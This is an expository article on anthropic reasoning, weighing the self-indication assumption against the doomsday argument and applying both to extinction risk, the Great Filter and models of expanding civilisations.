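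One of Ćirković's examples shows another fault in the size penalty. In it, one universe is uniform, and the other has a million times the volume but galaxies in only a millionth of its space. Both contain the same number of observers, so SIA favours neither. But the size penalty would favour the smaller one by a million to one, which is just as presumptuous in the opposite direction.

The second case is less damaging to SIA itself than Bostrom and Ćirković suppose. It concerns density, as Marochnik's theory does, so Neal's example of the star-beings applies to it too. They would take the discovery of life on a planet of their own star as evidence that such life is common, without using SIA. Neal admits that a factor of a trillion is harder to accept than a factor of 100. He imagines someone who first calculates that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then gets a billion from a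 more exact theory of gravity. Before checking for mistakes, this person would be almost certain that the larger figure was right. Part of Neal's answer is that our not having met anyone from elsewhere limits how crowded the galaxy can be. Many different facts could have made our existence likely, and because the total is limited, no single one of them gets the whole increase in probability.

### Bostrom's alternative

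Bostrom rejects SIA without accepting the doomsday conclusion. His theory uses observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's experience. Under it, you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from its reference class, which can change as you learn more about your situation.

In God's Coin Toss, for example, all the people can belong to one class before anyone looks at a room number, and heads has a probability of 1/2. After you see a low number, your class might contain only moments in which people know they are in rooms 1 to 10. Everyone in that class has a low number whichever way the coin fell, so yours doesn't favour heads, and the probability stays at 1/2. Similarly, someone alive today need not share a class with people born in the distant future. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that the doomsday argument is inconclusive. It depends on assumptions about the class that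 we are free to reject, and arguably should reject because of their strange consequences.

Neal thinks the freedom to choose a reference class is itself a fault. Bostrom likens choosing a class to choosing a prior, but Neal objects that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. He sees no reason why that judgement should affect our estimate of whether people will colonise the galaxy.

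Seeing a high room number would prove that the coin landed tails. If seeing a low number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, then looking can lower that probability but never raise it. You would know before looking that your confidence in heads would fall on average, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, makes this objection to a similar view held by David Builes. Bostrom's defenders have to reply that the ordinary rules do not cover information about who and when you are, which is a large exception to make to escape one argument.

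### Is there any other way out of the doomsday argument?

Adelstein thinks the doomsday argument can't be avoided without the self-indication assumption (SIA). If a world with many people is no likelier to contain you than a world with few, then learning that you were born early must make the smaller world more probable. Only giving more populous worlds a higher prior probability can cancel this effect, and SIA is the assumption that they should have one.

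He adds examples to show how strange the consequences of rejecting SIA are. In one, a device will destroy an otherwise safe and long-lived civilisation if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Anyone who rejects SIA should expect a 47, because that outcome would mean few people in total.

The argument works against anyone who imagines not knowing their birth rank, starts with even odds, and updates in the usual way. Dieks denies that someone who had forgotten the date should start with even odds. The published version of his paper (2007) ties this to the Sleeping Beauty problem. He argues that people who think the sleeper should give heads a probability of 1/3 ought to find the doomsday argument ineffective, while those who say 1/2, wrongly in his view, ought to accept it.

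Ćirković replies that Dieks gets his result only by weighting each hypothesis by its number of observers, which is SIA by another name. The arithmetic is the same, but Dieks's reason for the weighting concerns forecasts of events a certain time from now, and rival theories of the cosmos are not such forecasts. Dieks can therefore reject the doomsday argument without obviously having to agree with the philosopher.

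Monton tries to keep SIA and still avoid the philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom's example depends on nobody knowing their cosmic birth rank, so that SIA raises the probability of the more populous theory and nothing lowers it. In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), Monton argues that other facts can serve in place of a birth rank. He was alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for one particular minute on 9 April 2002. Whether anyone would be there then doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Under SSA, the chance that this person would be *him* is one divided by the total number of people, which gives the full doomsday shift. If the two cosmic theories agree about the population of some such region, the same shift cancels the effect of SIA and the physicists return to even odds.

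Bradley's *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (2005) defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's construction fails. The weak point seems to be the identifying fact, which exactly one observer must fit on either theory. An address on a named planet guarantees that, but nothing an observer can see does, because a universe a trillion times larger has a trillion times as many places that could produce someone with the same experiences. If the number of people who fit the description grows with the universe, the philosopher still has reason to prefer the larger universe.

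### Accepting the philosopher's conclusion

Other defenders of SIA have followed Olum in accepting the result. Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the problem in his 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, thinks accepting it gives a simple and fairly satisfying theory, while avoiding it leads to endless complications.

Among the points Adelstein takes up from Carlsmith is that nobody should be certain of SIA, so a sensible philosopher would still take the experiment seriously. If you give a 10% chance to some rival principle on which the two theories are equally likely, you give the less populous theory a probability of at least 5%. A result in its favour with a one-in-a-million chance of error would then make you all but certain of it, and you would refuse the second bet. This saves the philosopher from ruin, but only by limiting his trust in SIA, so it doesn't defend SIA itself.

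Carlsmith also points out that SSA has presumptuous consequences of its own. In Adelstein's version, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, all much like us. A philosopher who follows SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because otherwise we would come surprisingly late in the order of births.

The effects of SIA are confined to the past and present. It can make you confident that an unlikely event long ago led to a large population, but it never makes an unlikely future event probable just because many people would result, since your early birth rank cancels the effect. Adelstein considers the inference about the past harmless because we often infer improbable past events from their present traces, and he counts our existence as one such trace.

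Adelstein's positive argument for the presumptuous philosopher uses a googolplex of eggs (10 to the power 10^100). Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, he argues, you should strongly favour the hypothesis that they all hatched. This would be obvious if everyone had first spent a few seconds inside the egg thinking about their chances, and Adelstein doubts that those seconds could matter. But an egg that might have hatched is an actual object with a history, like a volunteer in Olum's waiting room. Someone who denies that there are merely possible people waiting to exist will say that the seconds matter a great deal, because a person who was already thinking in the egg learns something by hatching.

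### An infinite population

Bostrom's examples specify a finite universe because SIA has a more extreme consequence if the universe could be infinite. In a mailing-list exchange, Bostrom (1998) argued that if an infinite universe is possible, SIA makes it certain. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the infinite universe needs a prior probability above zero, and that a probability of one is not quite certainty. Bostrom answered that the conclusion is strong either way. SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers, so any positive prior for a universe with infinitely many observers rises to one against any finite alternative. No experiment with some chance of error could reverse this.

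The size-penalising prior does not clearly help here, because it would give an infinite universe a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by infinity has no definite value. Ćirković adds that SIA gives no basis for choosing between two theories that both imply infinitely many observers, which may be the choice cosmologists face.

Neal's method softens the result. He conditions on the fact that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories. A larger universe makes this more likely, roughly in proportion to its population, until such a person is almost certain to exist. Beyond that point, extra size does not raise the probability further. By his estimate, the universe would have to be larger than the part we can observe by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion to reach this limit. Below it, his method agrees with Olum's, so it leads to the same confidence about finite universes as the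 philosopher's.

Adelstein accepts the infinite population and goes further. He argues that SIA gives us strong reason to think that every possible person exists, because only then would your existence be guaranteed. He notes that some philosophers have independent reasons to believe this. David Lewis held that every possible world is real, and a good God might create everyone who could be created. But few people who turn to SIA to answer the doomsday argument expect it to give them strong reason to believe that every possible person exists. This seems the hardest objection to SIA to soften, because equal priors and modest confidence in SIA don't weaken the step from a finite number of people to an infinite one.

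### How the doomsday factor returns

Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman have proposed a method that rejects the philosopher's conclusion and restores the doomsday shift. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* calls it full indexical conditioning. With this method, a reasoner named Alice considers together the facts that somebody with all her memories exists and that, of all observers, she is the one doing the reasoning.

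Alice's memories include her birth rank, k. If the total number of humans, N, is at least k, exactly one person has that rank, and there is a tiny chance ε that this person has all her other characteristics. A longer human history gives Alice no more chances to exist, because the extra people have other ranks. The probability that she exists is therefore ε for any such N. The chance that she is the one selected from N people is 1/N. Multiplying the two gives ε/N, which is the doomsday factor.

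Olum's calculation has the same first part, but he splits it into two factors, N and 1/N, which cancel. Neal gets the same result in one step, because a person with your rank and memories is equally likely to exist for any N large enough to include your rank. Brewer and colleagues then multiply by another 1/N for the selection. In the philosopher's case, where ranks are unknown, the factor for existence is N and the factor for selection is 1/N, so the number of observers makes no difference as long as there is at least one.

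| Method | Weight on a human total of N, birth rank known | Weight on a cosmic total of N, rank unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/N | 1 |
| SSA with SIA | 1 | N |
| Neal's method | 1 | N |
| Full indexical conditioning | 1/N | 1 |

The new method gives the same answers as SSA in both cases, so it has the same odd consequences. If Alice learned that she was the last human alive, she would have to lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this. They say that any statistical method misleads people who happen to get unusual data, and that strong historical evidence would easily outweigh the effect.

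The disagreement with Olum and Neal is about whether Alice's second fact, that the person with all her memories is *her*, adds evidence once we know that the world contains such a person. Neal considered this idea in 2006 and rejected it because he thought it would require each person to have a unique "essence" beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues say that the selection requires no such essence and only expresses our inability to predict which observer will be using the method. But this again limits the selection to observers who actually exist, a limit that SIA's defenders reject.

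## What does the argument imply for the odds of human extinction?

If SIA is right, our early birth rank doesn't change the odds of extinction, as long as each hypothesis implies the same number of observers in exactly our situation, knowing what we know about when and where we live. Olum's example meets this condition, though some others don't. The condition matters because SIA and SSA together weight each hypothesis by that number, while the total number of observers cancels out.

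Each of Olum's two futures contains one person with your birth rank, so the odds of extinction stay the same. If two hypotheses differ in how many people are in your position, the odds change, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) can make extinction more likely instead of less.

Where the condition holds, an estimate of the risk depends on the dangers themselves. Olum finds this sensible, since the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth shouldn't depend on what the impact would do to us. He still thinks we are in danger, because we now have the technology to destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards. In his view, it hardly matters how long humanity took to reach this point. If we get through this period, he expects us to colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. His paper ends by urging people to work to reduce the serious dangers, even if they are no larger than they first appear.

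### Many civilisations

Rejecting SIA doesn't automatically restore the classic doomsday argument, because other civilisations may exist. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) starts from inflation, the theory that the universe began with a burst of extremely fast expansion. Most versions imply an infinite space in which every physically possible history happens somewhere. Civilisations of every lifespan would then exist, and under SSA you are a random draw from all their members.

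The cancellation then works as in Olum's calculation, but it doesn't require SIA because the extra people are real. The probability that your civilisation will last is the fraction of civilisations that do.

That fraction is hard to reconcile with our own position. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), Olum estimates that a civilisation spread across a galaxy like ours could occupy a billion planets with ten billion people on each, or 10^19 people in all. Even if only 10% of the civilisations existing today were that large and the rest were like ours, only about one observer in 100 million would belong to a small one. Civilisations that had spread to other galaxies, or captured most of their stars' energy, would make us even more unusual. Olum concludes that either our picture of the universe or the practice of treating ourselves as typical observers is wrong.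 The best explanation he can find is a series of obstacles to growth. Nine obstacles that each stopped nine civilisations in ten would let only one in a billion grow large, but he considers even this a stretch.

Ho and Monton (2004), in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, reply that an improbable observation need not refute anything. Their character Barb measures her home at 917.354628 square feet, a size that fewer than one observer in a billion could report. This should not alarm her, because any other exact measurement would have been just as improbable. Likewise, a member of a civilisation that had colonised exactly 17,000 galaxies could call that number surprising.

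Ho and Monton are right that Olum can't reject a theory merely because it made our situation a one-in-a-billion chance. But nobody has a rival theory that predicts Barb's exact floor area, whereas a theory on which hardly any civilisation grows large does predict a situation like ours. Ho and Monton accept that our being in a small civilisation could count in favour of such a theory. How much this should change our beliefs depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand.

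Ćirković (2005), in *Too Early?*, answers that few civilisations have become large *so far*, because the young universe had less of the material that makes rocky planets and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that can destroy life across much of a galaxy. In his simple model, the chance that a small civilisation has grown large rises with time t in proportion to 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how long the hostile conditions last. This resolves the puzzle if τ is much longer than the time that has passed, but with Olum's figures it would have to be about 100 million times longer, and no known hazard lasts nearly that long. Ćirković also allows for several obstacles in sequence, and eight would be enough if each had a τ ten times the time elapsed. This version is close to Olum's own series of obstacles. Ćirković also compares us only with observers alive now. Anyone who counts future observers,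 as in the doomsday argument, still has to explain why we aren't among them.

### The universal doomsday argument

Knobe and colleagues use the puzzle as evidence in their universal doomsday argument. If long-lived civilisations were common, we should expect to find ourselves late in the history of one. We don't find ourselves there, so such civilisations are probably rare, and ours will probably not be an exception.

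The argument raises the probability of some risks but not others. It gives us no reason to think a particular asteroid is more likely to hit us than astronomers estimate, because that asteroid's orbit threatens only us. But it does make it more probable that solar systems like ours usually contain many more asteroids than we have detected, because that would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere. For the same reason, we should worry more that supernovae in general are deadlier than we believe, but not that a specific nearby star will explode.

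Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, calculate how much difference this makes. If a fraction f of civilisations are long-lived, and each of these is R times as large as a short-lived one, then the average civilisation is 1 + f(R − 1) times as large as a short-lived one. Every civilisation has the same number of early members, so the probability that a randomly chosen observer is early is 1/[1 + f(R − 1)].

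Suppose that, before considering our position, every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Our chance of lasting is then the average value of f, weighted by the probability of our being early:

P(long-lived | early) = ∫ f/[1 + f(R − 1)] df ÷ ∫ 1/[1 + f(R − 1)] df

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals [1 − (ln R)/(R − 1)]/(R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the second equals (ln R)/(R − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(ln R) − 1/(R − 1), which is very nearly 1/(ln R) when R is large.

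If long-lived civilisations are a million times larger than short-lived ones, a uniform prior on f, the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, gives us about a 7% chance of lasting. The classic argument starts from the same even odds but gives about one in a million. The uniform prior would give way to that lower figure if all civilisations had to share one fate, so that f was either 0 or 1. A uniform prior also allows values such as 5%, which make our early position much less surprising than if every civilisation were long-lived, and still leave us a reasonable chance of lasting.

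The result gets worse with more threats. Gerig and colleagues suppose that civilisations face several independent threats, and give each threat its own uniform prior for the fraction that survive it. With N threats, the chance of surviving them all is roughly N!/(ln R)^N, as long as ln R is much larger than N. These are the figures when R is a million:

| Number of threats | Chance of survival before allowing for our early position | Chance afterwards |
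|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

The result also depends heavily on how the prior treats extreme possibilities. Gerig and colleagues compare two priors for an unknown number of threats, assuming that half of civilisations survive each threat. Both priors expect about three threats and initially give us roughly a 40% chance of survival. In one, the probability of facing many threats falls off very steeply (as a Gaussian, or bell curve), and our chance of survival drops to about 2%. In the other, it falls off more slowly (exponentially), and with R at a billion our chance drops to about four in a million. The argument magnifies the small prior probability that almost nobody survives, so it matters a great deal whether that probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion. We have little basis for choosing between such priors, so 7% is better read as an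 illustration than as a forecast.

The three authors disagree about SIA and leave it out of the calculation. SIA cancels the universal argument too, provided the same number of civilisations reach our stage under each hypothesis. The extra people in long-lived civilisations are not in our situation, so they don't affect the weights.

In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) argued that Olum's cancellation holds for a single civilisation but that the doomsday conclusion returns if there are many. He treats everyone who exists as drawn from a finite pool of possible people. With enough civilisations, everyone in the pool almost certainly exists, so additional people can't make your existence any more likely. Nothing then offsets the evidence that civilisations are usually short-lived. This argument works only if the pool is smaller than the number of people who exist, a limit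 that Olum's version of SIA doesn't have.

### A Great Filter ahead of us

Katja Grace found a case in which SIA itself raises the risk of extinction. Space near us looks empty, so almost no lifeless planet can have produced a civilisation that spreads and lasts. The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop the rest. It may lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail. Grace argues in the blog post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that under SIA the filter is probably ahead of us, because a late filter lets more planets get as far as we have.

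In a simple example, there are a million planets and two equally likely hypotheses. If the filter is early, one planet reaches our stage and then survives. If it is late, all million reach our stage and one survives. Each planet has the same number of people when it reaches our stage.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets that survive | 1 | 1 |
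| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability under SIA | about 1 in a million | almost 1 |
| Our chance of survival if the hypothesis is true | 1 | 1 in a million |

Before we apply SIA, our chance of survival is about one half, and nearly all of that comes from the early-filter hypothesis. After we apply it, each hypothesis contributes about one in a million, so our chance of survival is about two in a million.

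The classic doomsday argument compares worlds that differ only in how many people come after us. In Grace's comparison, the worlds also differ in how many people are at our own stage, as Grace explains in another post, *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. SSA can already favour the late filter, because a larger share of all observers are at our stage if the filter is late. SIA adds to that shift instead of undoing it.

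SIA alone doesn't produce this pessimism. It favours hypotheses on which many planets reach our stage, regardless of what happens to them next. A third hypothesis, on which all million planets reach our stage and survive, would get exactly the same weight from SIA as the late filter. Only the empty sky counts against this hypothesis, so the argument must also assume that surviving civilisations would spread, and that if they had, we would either notice them or not be here.

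Even then, the filter could be something other than extinction. A civilisation that chose to stay at home would leave the sky as empty as one that destroyed itself. A disaster couldn't explain the empty sky if its cause then spread through space, as an artificial intelligence might if it replaced its makers and colonised the galaxy.

In the honours thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applies SIA, SSA and a third rival principle to the filter. Grace finds that all three imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise expect, although SSA gives different results for some parameters. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of the thesis, identifies the third principle as Neal's method.

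*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* rejects the argument's first step, the inference from our existence to a large number of planets like ours. Suppose Alice knows nothing about astronomy and initially gives equal probability to every order of magnitude for the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. With Neal's method, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think this is far too much to learn from existing. With their method, she learns only that observers were reasonably likely to arise somewhere, which is compatible with an early filter.

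### Models of expanding civilisations

Grace's example fixes the number of survivors at one. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) instead model civilisations that spread between galaxies at a steady speed v and fill all the space they reach. A fraction q of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. New civilisations like ours can appear only in space that is still empty.

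The number of civilisations in our position is proportional to γ × e^(−γqv³s), where γ is the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, q is the fraction of them that expand, v is the speed at which they expand, and s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the fraction of space still empty. Olson and Ord know so little about γ that they give every order of magnitude the same prior probability. Averaging over γ then gives each pair of values for q and v a weight proportional to 1/(qv³). The weight is higher when few civilisations expand and those that do are slow, because many more like ours can then appear before space fills up.

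So SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each speed v by v³. Someone who considered a 50% and a 1% chance of expansion equally likely would become 98% confident of the lower figure, and their overall estimate would fall from about 25% to 2%. Olson and Ord assume SIA, while Gerig and colleagues set it aside, but the two calculations adjust the prior in nearly the same way. If q is equally likely to be anything from one in a million to 1, the average chance of expansion after the adjustment is again about 7%.

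Like Grace's filter, q covers every reason for not expanding, including a decision not to. But Olson and Ord show that the benign reasons can't account for the whole shift. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it, SIA lowers the estimate of each by the same rule, and so raises the estimated risk from every danger that all civilisations must face.

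The effect on speed can be tested. Someone who thinks top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord therefore predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to the stars at 20% of the speed of light, will meet frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel turned out to be practical, that would count against SIA or their model of the universe, and so against the extra risk of extinction. A perfect search of the sky that found nobody would also undo the shift in v, but only our own successful expansion would undo the shift in q, and we would no longer need the estimate by then.

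These results depend on the model as well as on SIA. Someone already certain that expansion is impossible would not revise that belief. The wide prior for γ matters too, because a firm belief that civilisations are rare would limit how far SIA could shift probability towards crowded universes. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* presents a more detailed model of the same kind and applies SIA, SSA and an approach based on decisions instead of probabilities.

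*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a simpler model. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler had argued that nobody in our galaxy has ever launched aggressive self-copying probes, because the probes would have overrun the Earth before we evolved. Kipping extends this argument to the whole universe. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half of the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced them.

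Kipping then assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the rate λ at which such probes appear. The number of observers like us is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant and e^(−kλ) is the fraction of space still untouched. This number peaks when kλ = 1, so SIA most favours a universe that is about 63% full (1 − 1/e). Without something to suppress observers, SIA would lead us to expect a sky crowded with observers. Kipping takes this as tacit support for the probes but notes that other explanations are possible.

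This conclusion differs from Grace's. By tying the number of probes to the number of civilisations, Kipping in effect holds q fixed, so the model can't show whether civilisations like ours usually fail. The danger in the model comes from other civilisations' probes. Kipping also describes the weighting as heuristic, because it covers only the present and leaves out how long civilisations last.

### Simulated observers

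In the thesis, Grace points out that you could start with only a one-in-a-billion probability that half of the filter lies ahead, expect almost no filter otherwise, and still end up fairly confident of a large one after the shift. Xu quotes this passage in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post that draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, and objects that SIA can favour other hypotheses just as strongly.

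A civilisation that had spread across galaxies might run computer simulations of earlier ones. If it used even a small part of its resources this way, simulated people who seem to live on an early Earth could vastly outnumber the real ones. Xu supposes a trillion times as many per galaxy as a late filter would allow. SIA then favours a universe with expansion and simulations over one with a late filter by a trillion to one, because a late filter leaves nobody to run the simulations. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to be extremely sure that such simulations are impossible or that simulated people have no experiences.

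Xu doesn't endorse SIA and only asks where it leads. The objection works against anyone who accepts Grace's argument because of the number of observers, but it offers little reassurance. If we are simulated, our future depends on whoever runs the simulation. Some people may also want to plan for the case where we are not simulated, because their choices would affect far more there. In that case only unsimulated observers count, and a late filter again provides more of them at our stage than an early one does.
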